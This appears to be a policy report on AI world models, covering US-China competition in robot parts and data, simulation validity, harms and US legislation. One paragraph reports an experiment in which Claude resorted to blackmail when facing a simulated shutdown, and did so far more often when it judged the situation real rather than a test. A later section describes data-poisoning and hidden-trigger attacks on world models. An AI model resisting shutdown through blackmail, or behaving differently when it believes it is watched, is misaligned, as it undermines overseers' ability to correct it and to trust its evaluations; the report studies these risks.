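Europe also has strong researchers in world models. Its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to an American company. Wayve, also in London, has built world models for driving since 2023, and Yann LeCun's company is in Paris.

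In China, Tencent's HY-World 2.0 competes with Marble, and Alibaba also has a world model. Chinese robot makers are working on world models too. Unitree published an open model in September 2025 that combines a world model with robot control, and AgiBot planned to release GO-3, its next general model for robots, in autumn 2026. According to Counterpoint, robot developers are increasingly adding world models to vision-language-action models.

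The most direct evidence of a Chinese lead came in June 2026, when the start-up Manifold AI ranked first on a world-model benchmark, ahead of Nvidia. This suggests that newcomers can compete with the best-known supplier of robot models, and that an American lead could disappear quickly. But first place on one benchmark may not last, and Nvidia released new simulation models in November.

The *What-If World* results are evidence against a Chinese lead, since the two best models were both American and Tencent's HunyuanVideo did poorly. However, HunyuanVideo is openly available and the top two models are not, so the gap may be between open and closed models rather than between countries. Nvidia's small open model did not do well either.

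These results fit the view in the Stanford brief that American and Chinese companies are both among the leaders. American developers probably have a small advantage in the variety of their systems and how much they have tested them on robots. This advantage is much smaller than China's lead in humanoid shipments, and a single strong release could reverse it.

A lead in one field could help in the other. A company with thousands of robots at work can record what happens when they push, lift and drop things, and use the recordings to train better models. A company with a better model can run it on another company's robot, and American university laboratories already use Unitree's machines for research. Unitree is putting more money and staff into world models than into anything else, according to eWeek's *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near ‘ChatGPT Moment’*. Wang described the company as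 "lagging" in real-world uses of physical AI and called the robots' AI models the industry's biggest bottleneck.

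## What would the United States lack if world models succeeded?

American companies could build robots for world models to control, but without Chinese parts they would struggle to build them cheaply or in large numbers. By one 2025 estimate, avoiding Chinese suppliers nearly triples the cost of a humanoid robot's parts. Recordings of robots doing physical work are scarce everywhere, and China is setting up more places to make them. The main American advantage is computing power. Wald's description of an American "brain" without a body is broadly right about cost, but it omits Japan and Germany, which make some of the most precise parts.

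### The comparison with 5G

Wald expects a bottleneck like the one in 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. Phones connect to these networks through radio equipment on masts and rooftops. American companies design many of the chips inside the phones, but none is a major supplier of the radio equipment. Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea together had 96 per cent of the world market for it in the first half of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group* (2026).

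Some American carriers had bought equipment from Huawei and ZTE before Washington designated both companies national security risks in 2020. Removing it has been slow and expensive. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, pays carriers to remove and replace the equipment. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the FCC put the full cost at $4.98 billion, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC requests more rip-and-replace funding* (2024). For a time the FCC could cover only about 39.5 per cent of approved costs. A December 2024 law let it borrow the rest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). By June 2026, carriers had finished 53 of the 126 projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026).

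The comparison holds in part, because a warehouse that had organised its work around Chinese robots could face the same trouble if Washington later banned them.

But the United States never went without 5G equipment, because its carriers bought from allies. The three biggest suppliers in North America in 2025 were Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, according to TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026). No ally has a comparable supplier of complete humanoid robots, since Chinese companies make nearly all of them. The United States does have its own robot makers, such as Tesla, Figure and Agility, whereas it had no comparable maker of 5G radio equipment.

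The bigger difference is that switching to another robot brand may not end the dependence on Chinese parts. A carrier could replace a Huawei antenna with a Nokia one, but a robot assembled in Texas may still have Chinese magnets in every joint.

### A humanoid robot, part by part

The parts for one humanoid cost between $30,000 and $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, published in April 2026. Actuators, the units that move the joints, account for 40 to 60 per cent of that. An actuator usually combines a motor, a gear or screw, and a sensor that measures position. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its hands.

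The capacity shares in the table come from McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* (2026).

| Part | What it does | Who makes it | How concentrated supply is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors and their electronics | Turn electricity into movement | Many suppliers, including those of electric-car makers | Low. China has 30% of capacity for the electronics, Japan 20%, South Korea 15% |
| Magnets | Make a small motor strong | Mostly Chinese companies | Very high. China has 90% of capacity, Japan and the United States 3% each |
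| Gears | Slow the motor and multiply its turning force | Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) | High |
| Screws | Turn rotation into a straight push, for example in a leg | SKF (Sweden), Schaeffler (Germany), THK and NSK (Japan) | High |
| Bearings and position sensors | Let a joint turn smoothly and measure its angle | Chinese, Japanese and German companies | Moderate. China has 40% of capacity for each |
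| Force and touch sensors | Measure how hard the robot pushes or grips | ATI (United States), OnRobot (Denmark), start-ups | High, with small producers |
| Batteries | Supply power | CATL (China), LG and Samsung SDI (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | Low |
| Main computer | Interprets camera images and chooses movements | Mostly Nvidia (United States); Tesla uses its own | High |

Some of these parts, such as the gears, are hard to copy. An electric motor spins fast but weakly, while a robot's elbow has to move slowly and with force. In a harmonic drive, an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible steel cup with teeth around the outside, pressing them into a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the plug moves the cup by only two teeth. The motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, and the turning force rises almost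 a hundredfold. The drive is hard to make because the teeth must fit with no slack while the steel bends millions of times without cracking. McKinsey says new capacity needs special tools and long testing by customers.

Japan still leads in gears, but its lead in this type looks fragile. According to Humanoid.guide (2026), Harmonic Drive has half the market, while Chinese makers have 42 per cent and a cost advantage of 30 to 70 per cent.

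The United States depends on China most directly for magnets. Strong magnets contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal. China mines about 69 per cent of the world's rare earths and processes 90 per cent, and it has recently changed its export licensing. Elon Musk has said that magnet supply affected production of Optimus.

Every country has the same problem with other parts. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a Georgetown University primer for policymakers, cites financial analysts who found that only torque sensors, touch sensors and planetary roller screws could not yet be mass-produced. A shortage of those would slow Chinese robot makers as well.

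A Chinese ranking of national strength in robot parts such as motors, gears, screws and sensors closely fits Wald's account. It gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C, but gives American companies an A for computing and data processing. *Embodied AI* (2026), a study by MERICS, a German institute that specialises in China, reports the grades.

### The cost of leaving out Chinese parts

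In 2025 the American bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for a humanoid cost about $46,000 from Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 from others, according to Trader Joe (2026), in *Humanoid Buy #2*. RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) gives what is almost certainly the same estimate, with $131,000 as the higher figure and Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 as the robot. The difference is

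$131,000 − $46,000 = $85,000

so the version without Chinese suppliers costs about 2.8 times as much. Suppose the robot did work worth $40,000 a year. It would pay for its parts in about 14 months with Chinese suppliers and in more than three years without them. Real payback times would be longer, because few humanoids can yet do a person's full job.

The estimate covers only parts, not assembly, software or development, and applies to one design at 2025 prices. Engineers who knew they couldn't buy from China might design a different robot, and suppliers elsewhere would charge less for larger orders. The quoted figures don't include the number of robots assumed, which could change the result a great deal.

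Morgan Stanley does not expect the gap to close soon. In *Humanoids*, it forecasts that a humanoid robot will cost about $50,000 in rich countries by 2050, but as little as $15,000 in poorer countries that rely more on Chinese suppliers. A forecast that far ahead is mostly guesswork, though the ratio between the two prices is similar to today's.

Cost is an obstacle in China too. The Chinese broker Guotai Securities calculated that a humanoid robot in a factory would have to cost no more than 160,000 yuan, about $22,000, to pay for itself within two years. According to MERICS, industrial humanoids in China cost two to three times that.

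### Why robot data is scarce

Action-labelled data records the commands sent to a robot's motors, along with what its sensors detected before and after each one. An ordinary video of someone picking up a mug doesn't record how hard the fingers squeezed, or what commands a robot's motors would need to do the same.

Zhang and colleagues call robot data the scarcest input for world models, because developers can't copy it from the web and have to operate real machines to get it. Recording happens in real time. With teleoperation, a person moves a set of controls, the robot copies the movement, and a computer stores both, so one operator produces at most an hour of data per hour of work. Recordings from different robots are hard to combine, since a two-fingered gripper and a five-fingered hand need different commands for the same mug. MERICS says this lack of standard hardware and software is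 one reason companies find it difficult to share data.

Robots can record data while they work, and their customers help pay for it. The United States is strong in this kind of data collection because of Waymo's driverless taxis and Amazon's million warehouse robots. But a taxi's recordings are of little use for teaching a robot hand to grip, and they belong to one company. Zhang and colleagues worry that firms with large fleets will pull further ahead of universities and start-ups, as well as foreign competitors.

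China also has state-backed training centres. One in Beijing reported having more than 120 robots practising in over 30 settings, from factories to elderly care, according to *The Deployment Gap* (Cheung, 2026). If each robot recorded for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, the centre would produce 240,000 hours of robot data annually, compared with the under 62 hours used for V-JEPA 2. China's current Five-Year Plan calls for the state to coordinate such "embodied intelligence training grounds", as translated in *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy* (Six Degrees of Robotics).

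Cheung thinks deploying robots will lead to more deployment, because working robots produce data that improves the next ones, better robots are less risky to buy, and more buyers mean more data. VerWey describes a similar loop that also includes investment, but presents it as a theory. The loop depends on robots doing varied and useful work. A robot that moves the same box 10,000 times soon has little new to record, and one that dances in a shopping centre doesn't learn useful tasks such as packing.

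Most Chinese humanoids have not yet worked in factories or warehouses. TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026) concludes that limited production and high prices make large-scale data collection with humanoids difficult in the near term. China has built much of what the loop needs, but there is little evidence yet that the loop is running.

### "Two Loops" and the limits of export controls

In March 2026, a month before Politico's feature, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, published a working paper on this advantage, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). *Two Loops* describes a digital cycle and a physical one. In the digital cycle, Chinese laboratories publish their AI models for anyone to download, and other developers adapt them and share the results. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by the end of 2025.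 In the physical cycle, factories and robot makers deploy AI, collect data from its use and improve the models with that data.

Small, specialised models connect the digital and physical loops. A factory can take a free model, train it further on pictures from its own production line and run it on modest hardware. Luong argues that US export controls on advanced chips can slow the digital loop but are poorly suited to stopping the physical one, because a small factory model doesn't need those chips.

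The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that it holds for robots. Luong's main factory example is a plant in Guangdong where cameras and AI improved quality inspection. Repair rates fell by 20 per cent, and the plant saved more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. But a camera above a production line records scratches and missing screws, not what happens when a hand pushes something, so even years of such data might not help a humanoid robot much.

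Luong also describes obstacles within China, where the data law limits sharing between companies and well-annotated data is scarce. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". The government has responded with a national data registry and accounting rules that let companies list data as an asset.

Zhang and colleagues agree that chip controls do not cover data and deployment. They are less sure how much this matters, and write that it is uncertain whether China's approach can reduce its need for the most advanced computing.

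### How much computing power do world models need?

Video is expensive to learn from because there is so much of it. Even after the compression in Cosmos-Predict2, a 720p frame has 160 × 90 = 14,400 positions. With every four frames merged into one, video at 24 frames a second comes to

14,400 × 6 = 86,400 positions per second

In the same second, a person speaks two or three words. The network can group neighbouring positions together, but it still has thousands of items to process. The most common network design compares each item with every other, so doubling the length of a clip quadruples the number of comparisons.

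According to Luong's figures, an early Cosmos model learned from 9,000 trillion tokens, the small units into which developers divide data. That is 250 times the 36 trillion used to train Alibaba's largest language model of 2025. But Luong calls Cosmos an outlier, and a patch of video usually contains much less information than a piece of a word.

World models don't always need more computing power than language models. The largest training run in Luong's comparison was for xAI's Grok 4, a language model. The Institute for Security and Technology reports early tests in which JEPAs matched generative models with 1.5 to 6 times less training data, but says nobody knows whether this will hold at larger scale. Generative models cost more, but the British driving company Wayve found that its generative model improved predictably with more data and computing power, which makes spending on them easier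 to justify.

Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. A Bank of America estimate puts the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion, which still leaves a wide gap. The American money can pay for training large video models, generating practice scenes for robots and running thousands of simulated tests at once, where American chips matter most. It helps much less with adapting a small model to one job in one factory.

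The United States also depends on foreign manufacturing for its AI chips, since Nvidia designs them but relies mainly on factories in Taiwan to make them.

### Could allies supply the body?

An American robot maker can already buy gears from Japan, screws from Germany and batteries from South Korea. Chinese companies buy from the same countries. According to MERICS, Schaeffler, THK and NSK supply 90 per cent of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. America's allies therefore have an advantage over China in some of the parts that are hardest to make.

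They can't do the same for magnets, at least not soon. Even if the United States bought every magnet that China didn't make, it would have a tenth of current capacity, and carmakers would also want those magnets. Cheung notes that in 2025 the US Department of War guaranteed the American producer MP Materials a minimum price for ten years, a sign of how hard it is to compete with Chinese producers without help.

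Suppliers in allied countries also work with Chinese companies. McKinsey describes a large car-parts company that agreed to develop or supply actuators for three humanoid makers, including China's Leju, within five months. An investment arm of Germany's Bosch has a joint venture with Galbot, another Chinese maker.

McKinsey also describes a standoff that keeps parts expensive. Suppliers won't build dedicated factories until robot makers place large orders, and robot makers can't sell many robots until parts get cheaper. A breakthrough in world models could end this standoff by making robots useful enough to order in bulk. Wald's bottleneck might then last only until new factories opened, which would take some years. However, China would get the same boost and would start with more factories.

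### Could simulation and human video replace robot data?

Recent results suggest Luong goes too far in writing that no amount of synthetic data can replicate what companies gather from real deployments. Some robots have learned to handle real objects from demonstrations recorded inside a world model, and GR00T 2 and V-JEPA 2 learned partly from video instead of robot recordings.

These substitutes still leave gaps, because video doesn't show force and current world models are bad at predicting when a robot will fail. Practice inside the models may therefore leave out the cases a robot most needs to see. Real recordings will probably still be needed for touch and for checking the simulation, but in much smaller amounts than one would expect from a race to deploy the most robots.

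Chinese companies also use simulation. Galbot built a simulated collection of hand grasps, and Unitree trains complex movements in simulation, both with Nvidia's software. Simulation reduces the value of China's larger number of robots, but both countries can use it, and the one with more computing power can run more of it.

### The Nvidia and Unitree robot

On 1 June 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a humanoid robot for researchers that combined the two countries' strengths. Unitree supplies the body, which is almost six feet tall and weighs 150 pounds. Sharpa, which is based in Singapore, supplies the five-fingered hands, and Nvidia supplies the computer and software. The first users include the Stanford Robotics Center, at Wald's university. Unitree is due to start selling the robot in late 2026.

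The robot's computer and body share a battery that holds 0.972 kilowatt-hours and lasts about three hours. At its highest setting, Nvidia's computer draws 130 watts, so over three hours it would use 0.39 kilowatt-hours, or 40 per cent of the battery. A less efficient chip would leave the robot less time to work or less power to move.

Nvidia has tried to limit the security risk of using a Chinese robot body. Software updates for the robot's other systems must pass through Nvidia's chip, which can check that they are authentic, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nvidia to Work with US, European Humanoid Robot Makers* (2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia looks beyond China’s Unitree for its humanoid robot push* reports that the company also plans similar robots with American, European and South Korean makers.

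Chinese robot makers depend on the United States too. Unitree, AgiBot, UBTech and Galbot were among the first companies to receive Nvidia's latest robot computer. MERICS points out that US export controls have not focused on such chips, so Washington could still put pressure on Chinese robot makers by restricting them. That pressure might not last, since Unitree's smaller G1 humanoid already contains no American components, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*. Unitree still trains robots with Nvidia's software, but replacing a chip in a simple robot may be easier for China than replacing Chinese magnets will be for the United States.

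Washington may break up the partnership first. TrendForce reports that the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies the same month the robot was announced, and that in July the FCC announced plans to restrict imports of new foreign-made humanoids. If the restrictions cover research machines, American laboratories could lose access to a Chinese robot for their experiments before anyone else offers a robot at a similar price.

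## Which harms would rules for language models miss?

Rules written for language models would almost entirely miss the danger of using a realistic but inaccurate simulation as evidence that a machine is safe. Most of the other harms in the April warning are older ones that world models could make worse, including surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses. The claims that weak states could develop advanced weapons in simulation and that people will retreat into virtual worlds are still mostly speculation. Regulators already deal with some of these harms, and for cars they have gone further than the warning suggests.

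### Is the simulated world true enough?

Rules for language models address content, such as whether an answer is false, biased or dangerous. Rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, address authority, meaning which actions an agent may take and who oversees it. Zhang and colleagues argue that with world models, someone must also establish validity, meaning whether the learned environment matches reality closely enough for its intended use.

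How closely a world model must match reality depends on how it is used. An architect showing a client a new hospital wing needs only a convincing picture, but a fire commander choosing an evacuation route needs to know that the road is open. An error in the model can affect every machine that trains in it and every safety certificate that relies on it.

Invented but plausible numbers show how this could happen to the car in the Stanford brief, whose developers train and test it in a simulation that understates skidding in rain. Ignoring reaction time, a car's stopping distance is

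d = v² / (2 × μ × g)

where v is its speed, g is gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and μ measures how well the tyres grip the road. Suppose the simulation sets μ at 0.6 for a wet road when the true value is 0.4. The car can see 40 metres ahead, and it learns to drive as fast as it can while still being able to stop within that distance.

| | In the simulation | On the real road |
|---|---|---|
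| Grip in the rain (μ) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Highest speed that allows a stop within 40 metres | 78 km/h | 64 km/h |
| Stopping distance at 78 km/h | 40 metres | 60 metres |
| Speed after braking for 40 metres from 78 km/h | 0 km/h | 45 km/h |

The car learns to drive at 78 km/h in the rain. Engineers then run 10,000 simulated emergency stops, and the car passes every one because the test uses the same wrong value for grip as its training did. On a real road, it would hit a stopped lorry at 45 km/h.

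The simulated pictures of a rainy street would pass a content rule. The car would also pass a rule about authority, because it had permission to drive and kept to the speed limit. Neither rule would lead anyone to measure the car's grip on the road.

A few braking tests on a real wet track would expose this error, and a competent car company would run them. The argument is stronger for events that are too rare or dangerous to stage, which a learned model is also more likely to get wrong. Bariach points out in *When AI & Human Worlds Collide* that AI systems tend to lose rare events first, such as a child running into traffic.

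### What existing rules already cover

Engineers have long had to check whether simulations are valid, though the question is new to AI policy. The US Department of Defense (DoD) replaced a 2002 memorandum on simulation with a manual in December 2024. The manual (DoD, 2024) requires testers to approve each simulation for a particular use, normally after comparing its results with live tests. They may not validate a simulation with the data its developers used to build it. Under these rules, someone would normally have to brake a real vehicle on a wet road before relying on simulated braking.

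Car regulators have reached a similar position. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools are credible, run track tests and real-world trials, record safety data in the vehicle and monitor its performance after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposal from the same month that would also require them to document the limits of each simulation tool.

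These rules are the strongest reply to the rain example, but they don't bind American manufacturers. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a March 2026 briefing from the law firm Sidley, explains that each country decides whether to adopt the rules and that the United States almost certainly won't copy the text. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and as of that briefing there was no federal regulation specifically for automated driving. Federal officials can order a recall, but usually only after a defect has shown up on the road.

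Medical rules have a different gap. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a 2023 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how device makers can show that a simulation built from physical or biological principles is credible. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* explains that this guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning models. The FDA reviews AI devices, but a company that tested a surgical robot inside a learned world model could not use this guidance to show that the model was sound.

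The Institute for Security and Technology also finds a gap in the Pentagon's separate manual for testing AI systems, which it says does not cover whether the simulated world used for training is trustworthy. The simulation manual doesn't fill this gap, because it covers simulations that supply test results. The AI manual (DoD, 2024) also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature, and many world models use one or both.

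The institute also examined the National Institute of Standards and Technology's supplement on generative AI. The supplement covers privacy, information security and suppliers, which all matter for world models, but it was written mainly for language models. Aviation, nuclear and medical regulators each cover some of the remaining uses.

Even an accurate simulation can mislead if the system behaves differently when tested. The institute cites an Anthropic experiment in which the language model Claude faced a simulated shutdown. Claude used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of cases when it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it concluded that the situation was a test. The institute suggests that an agent with a better model of reality might be better at spotting a test, though nobody appears to have shown this with a robot.

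### Surveillance

To build a world model of a home, hospital or street, developers need recordings of the place and the people in it. This gives them a reason to install more cameras and microphones and to keep what they record.

Zhang and colleagues worry even more about what a model could infer. In an office where ceiling sensors record moving shapes but no faces, for example, a model could follow each shape from its desk and work out who visits the company counsellor every Tuesday, even if nobody had labelled the room or the visits. A common legal safeguard, collecting only the data a task needs, is hard to apply here because developers often don't know which data a simulation needs until they have built it.

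Companies are already collecting data in homes. Bariach's January 2026 essay describes a household robot from 1X whose recordings help improve the company's world model. At the time, people were still helping to control the robot remotely, so a stranger might see into someone's kitchen. There is much less evidence about what world models can infer, and no public case appears to show one revealing private information that the model's owners hadn't set out to find.

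Simulation could also protect privacy. A car company that trains on simulated streets needs less footage of real ones, though it would still need some to check the simulation. People gain privacy only if the company records less.

World models could make surveillance worse. Phones already reveal where people go, and face recognition can identify them in a crowd. Privacy law often covers the raw recordings but offers weaker protection against profiles inferred from them. Rules about what a chatbot may say would not stop a landlord from keeping a continuous record of every tenant's movements.

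### Autonomous weapons and military simulation

Drones in Ukraine often struggle when the enemy jams or fakes their GPS signal. Older attack drones then estimate their position from their own movement, while newer ones compare camera images with the ground below. The Institute for Security and Technology expects world models to improve on both methods by giving a drone a fuller picture of its surroundings, so that it could steer towards a target without any outside signal. This would extend what drones can already do, so world models could plausibly worsen an existing harm.

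Zhang and colleagues also warn of escalation. Because armed forces keep secret the point at which a person hands control to a machine, one side in a crisis could mistake an automatic manoeuvre for a deliberate attack. The main counterargument is that cheap, capable drones also help defenders, including the United States and its allies. An American ban would not stop other countries from building them.

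The claim about military simulation is more speculative. States with nuclear or hypersonic weapons check their simulation software against decades of test data, much of it secret. The institute argues that a general world model could let less capable states develop advanced weapons much faster. In the Stanford HAI interview, Amy Zegart says non-state groups could also try out weapons and tactics in artificial environments.

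The validity argument also weakens this claim, because a government without test data can't tell whether its simulated missile behaves like a real one. Current world models often misjudge what happens when someone turns a bottle by 20 degrees, so they are a poor substitute for a missile test. The institute accepts that physical tests would still be necessary. The danger is more realistic for cheap drones, because a small group could rehearse an attack in simulation and then check the result with a real flight.

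### Corrupted training data

An attacker might tamper with the data a world model receives so that machines trained on its output learn the wrong lessons. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) tested such tampering on world models for driving. Given altered data, the models produced videos that looked normal but contained errors such as missing vehicles.

The effects on other software were measurable but small. Programs that detect objects around a car became slightly less accurate after training that included the altered videos. In a planning test, the collision rate rose by about a quarter, from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent, or four more collisions per 10,000 cases. The planning program's choices did not affect what happened next in the test, so the result doesn't show how often a real car would crash.

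The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a patient attacker could remove every example of a dangerous situation from the training data, so that the car never learns to handle it. The attacker could also plant a hidden trigger that causes unsafe behaviour later. Neither attack has yet been found in a commercial vehicle.

Tampering with training data is an old problem in machine learning, and it affects language models too. Companies can restrict access to their data, keep records of where it came from and test the finished car on real recordings that the attacker could not have touched. Security rules for language models would therefore help. But a rule about harmful output could miss the attack, because the damage can also be hidden in the world model, whose generated videos may look normal and harmless to people who check them by eye.

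### Who is liable after an accident?

Suppose a hospital robot misjudges a wet ramp and knocks over a patient. One company built the world model, another trained the robot's control program, a third supplied the sensors, and the hospital chose where to use it. Zhang and colleagues say a court would have to decide whether the hospital used the robot outside the setting where its makers had tested it, whether the operator knew enough to take over, and whether the model could work with those sensors.

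A court might not be able to determine why a robot caused harm. Bariach notes that the fault could lie in the agent's decisions, in the world model's physics or in how the two interact. A JEPA, a type of world model, makes the investigation harder because it doesn't produce images of its predictions. Investigators also can't rely on a world model to determine what would have happened if the robot had slowed down, since a model trained only on actual events can't always predict the effects of a different action.

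But courts already handle accidents involving aircraft and other products with many suppliers. In most US states, someone hurt by a defective product can claim compensation from the company that made or sold it without proving carelessness, so the patient might not need to know which supplier made the mistake. Other cases are simpler. When a Waymo car killed a well-known neighbourhood cat in San Francisco, there was little doubt about which company was responsible for the driving.

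The injured person usually still has to show that the product was defective, which could be difficult if it relies on a learned model. The UN driving rules help by requiring a record of safety data, but a robot in a hospital corridor may not have one. World models make an old legal problem harder, though the law still covers victims. No major court decision appears to have tested how much harder a world model makes it to prove a defect.

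### Control by a few firms

Action-labelled data could help companies that already run many robots pull further ahead. In the Stanford HAI interview, Fei-Fei Li says this is her greatest concern. Li's own start-up, World Labs, could benefit from public data. But the brief also discloses that Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, two companies that a campaign against concentration might hurt.

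For now, start-ups are competing with the largest technology companies. The Institute for Security and Technology even expects power to spread, because jet-engine makers and chemical companies own sensor data that the leading AI laboratories can't replace with more computing power.

Even in a market with many companies, a buyer can depend on one of them. For example, a city buying a self-driving shuttle needs to know what the shuttle will do if a cyclist falls in front of it, but the city can't safely test this many times on a street. The most useful simulation is often the manufacturer's own, since it includes details of the shuttle's sensors and known faults. The city then relies on the same company to build the shuttle and to show that it is safe. It may not be able to tell a good shuttle from one that does well only in situations the manufacturer chose.

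This part of the concentration problem is the closest to being new, and it follows from the validity argument. Competition law might stop a merger between two shuttle makers but would not normally give the city access to a simulation. Defence buyers are in a stronger position because DoD, in its simulation manual, tells officials to draft contracts that give the government access to the simulation tools and the reports on their accuracy. A city's transport department doesn't have to follow that manual and may lack the specialists to use such access.

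### Physical jobs

Factory robots have long replaced people in repetitive work, but driving, construction and much warehouse work have been harder to automate because conditions keep changing. World models could help machines handle those changes, which would extend automation to jobs that language models barely affect.

The evidence is strongest for driving, where driverless taxis are already in regular service. It is weak for humanoid robots, few of which work in factories or warehouses yet. Neither case shows how many workers have lost jobs because of a world model.

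Zhang and colleagues raise a less familiar concern, the loss of skill. A crane operator may spend 20 years learning how a heavy load swings in the wind. If an employer records enough of the operator's lifts, a developer can train a model on the recordings, and the company that owns the model then depends less on the operator. After some years without practice, the remaining staff may be unable to do the work when the system fails.

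The best argument for this kind of automation is that some of these jobs injure people. Bariach hopes that robots will take over work that is dangerous, dirty or dull. That would help workers who moved to safer jobs, but not those who couldn't find other work. Job loss from machines is an old harm, and any estimate of how much world models will add to it is a guess. Safety regulators won't address job loss, because a robot can meet every safety standard and still replace a worker.

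### Retreat into virtual worlds

The most speculative harm that The Decoder reported is the retreat into virtual worlds that Fisher predicts. A generative world model could create a place to suit one person, change it whenever that person got bored, and fill it with characters who were always pleased to see them.

Current systems are far from able to cause a general retreat into virtual worlds. Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for only up to about two minutes. Meta has spent heavily on virtual worlds, but hasn't persuaded many people to spend most of their time in them. Some people do already play video games or talk to chatbots so much that it harms them, and a more absorbing product could harm more people. That is a reason to worry about heavy use by some people, but it isn't enough to predict a general retreat.

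Even a large move into virtual worlds might not be harmful. *Masters of the Metaverse* describes the philosopher David Chalmers's view that, in future centuries, it may often be reasonable for people to move their lives to a virtual world, much as people now emigrate. Someone who can't easily leave home might gain friends and work there. The choice would be less free if the company that owned the world designed it to keep people from logging off.

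Rules for language models would cover part of this harm, because limits on manipulative chatbots could apply to what an AI companion says in a virtual world. A test of validity would not help, because someone can want to stay on a virtual beach even if its waves are physically impossible.

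## What has Washington done about robots and world models?

Washington has acted against foreign robots but has done very little about the AI models that control them. Since 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has refused to approve new models of most foreign-made mobile robots, which keeps them off the American market. Bills in Congress on a robotics commission and on government purchases of Chinese robots were still proposals when last reported. None of these measures sets a test of whether a world model is accurate enough to steer a machine among people.

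| Date | Step | What it does or would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Humanoid ROBOT Act (S. 3275) | Stop federal agencies buying AI-equipped humanoids from certain foreign suppliers | Proposal |
| December 2025 | Executive order on robotics | Officials were considering it | No sign of it by June 2026 |
| February and June 2026 | National Commission on Robotics Act (H.R. 7334 and S. 4686) | Create a commission to advise Congress | Proposal |
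| March 2026 | American Security Robotics Act | Limit government use of Chinese ground robots | Proposal |
| 22 July 2026 | GUARD Act provision in the yearly defence bill | Stop the Pentagon buying Chinese humanoids | Passed by the House only |
| 28 July 2026 | FCC ban | Keep new models of foreign-made mobile robots off the market | In force |
| 28 October 2026 | Trade proclamation on robots and machinery | Order negotiations | Issued, with no tariff yet |

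### The executive order and the robotics commission

In December 2025 Politico reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order on robotics for 2026. The trade journalist Demaitre (2026) reviewed federal robotics policy in June 2026 in *Effort to establish a National Commission on Robotics advances in Congress*. The review covered tariff investigations, several bills and a change to metal duties, but no such order, so President Trump had probably not signed one by then.

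Three House members of the newly revived Congressional Robotics Caucus introduced the commission bill in February 2026. Demaitre (2026) observed at the time, in *Bills introduced to strengthen U.S. robotics competitiveness, humanoid security*, that robotics had not been a top priority for lawmakers. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a matching bill on 4 June, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee. If the two chambers do not pass a bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

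The commission would have 18 members under the U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026). The four party leaders in Congress would choose three each and the president six. Any seat still empty after 45 days would disappear, so a president or party leader who was slow to fill seats would lose influence over the result.

The bill lists six subjects for the commission to study: American competitiveness, ways to keep a technological lead, foreign policies, investment and partnerships, recruiting talent, and supply chains. A seventh item covers anything else related to robotics. The list does not name AI or world models. It also leaves out safety, privacy and job losses, which are among the harms Wald wants governments to prepare for. Commissioners could take these up under the seventh item, but the bill calls for experts in robotics, its uses and its economics, who may not think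 to do so.

The commission would also be slow. The Commerce Department would have 30 days to set it up, and the final report would be due two years later. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the report would arrive around January 2029. In his fastest forecast, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, puts the "ChatGPT moment" for robots at about the same time.

Robot companies support the bill anyway. Jeff Burnstein, president of the Association for Advancing Automation, told Demaitre that the lack of a national strategy also slows American work on AI, since robots are the "physical" part of physical AI. Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Apptronik have all backed the commission or a national strategy. They would gain from federal attention, and some probably from federal money. Officials are evidently paying attention to the industry, since 13 companies formed a lobbying coalition, Robots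 for America, in May 2026 after a call from the White House science office, other agencies and the Senate.

### Purchase bans and a stalled defence bill

Several bills would stop the government from buying Chinese robots. The Humanoid ROBOT Act covers humanoids with built-in AI from companies that supply the armed forces of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The American Security Robotics Act, which also has sponsors from both parties, would limit federal use of Chinese humanoids, robot dogs and crawlers, according to Robotics Center's *Proposed Chinese Robot Ban Is Latest U.S. Tech Sovereignty Move* (2026).

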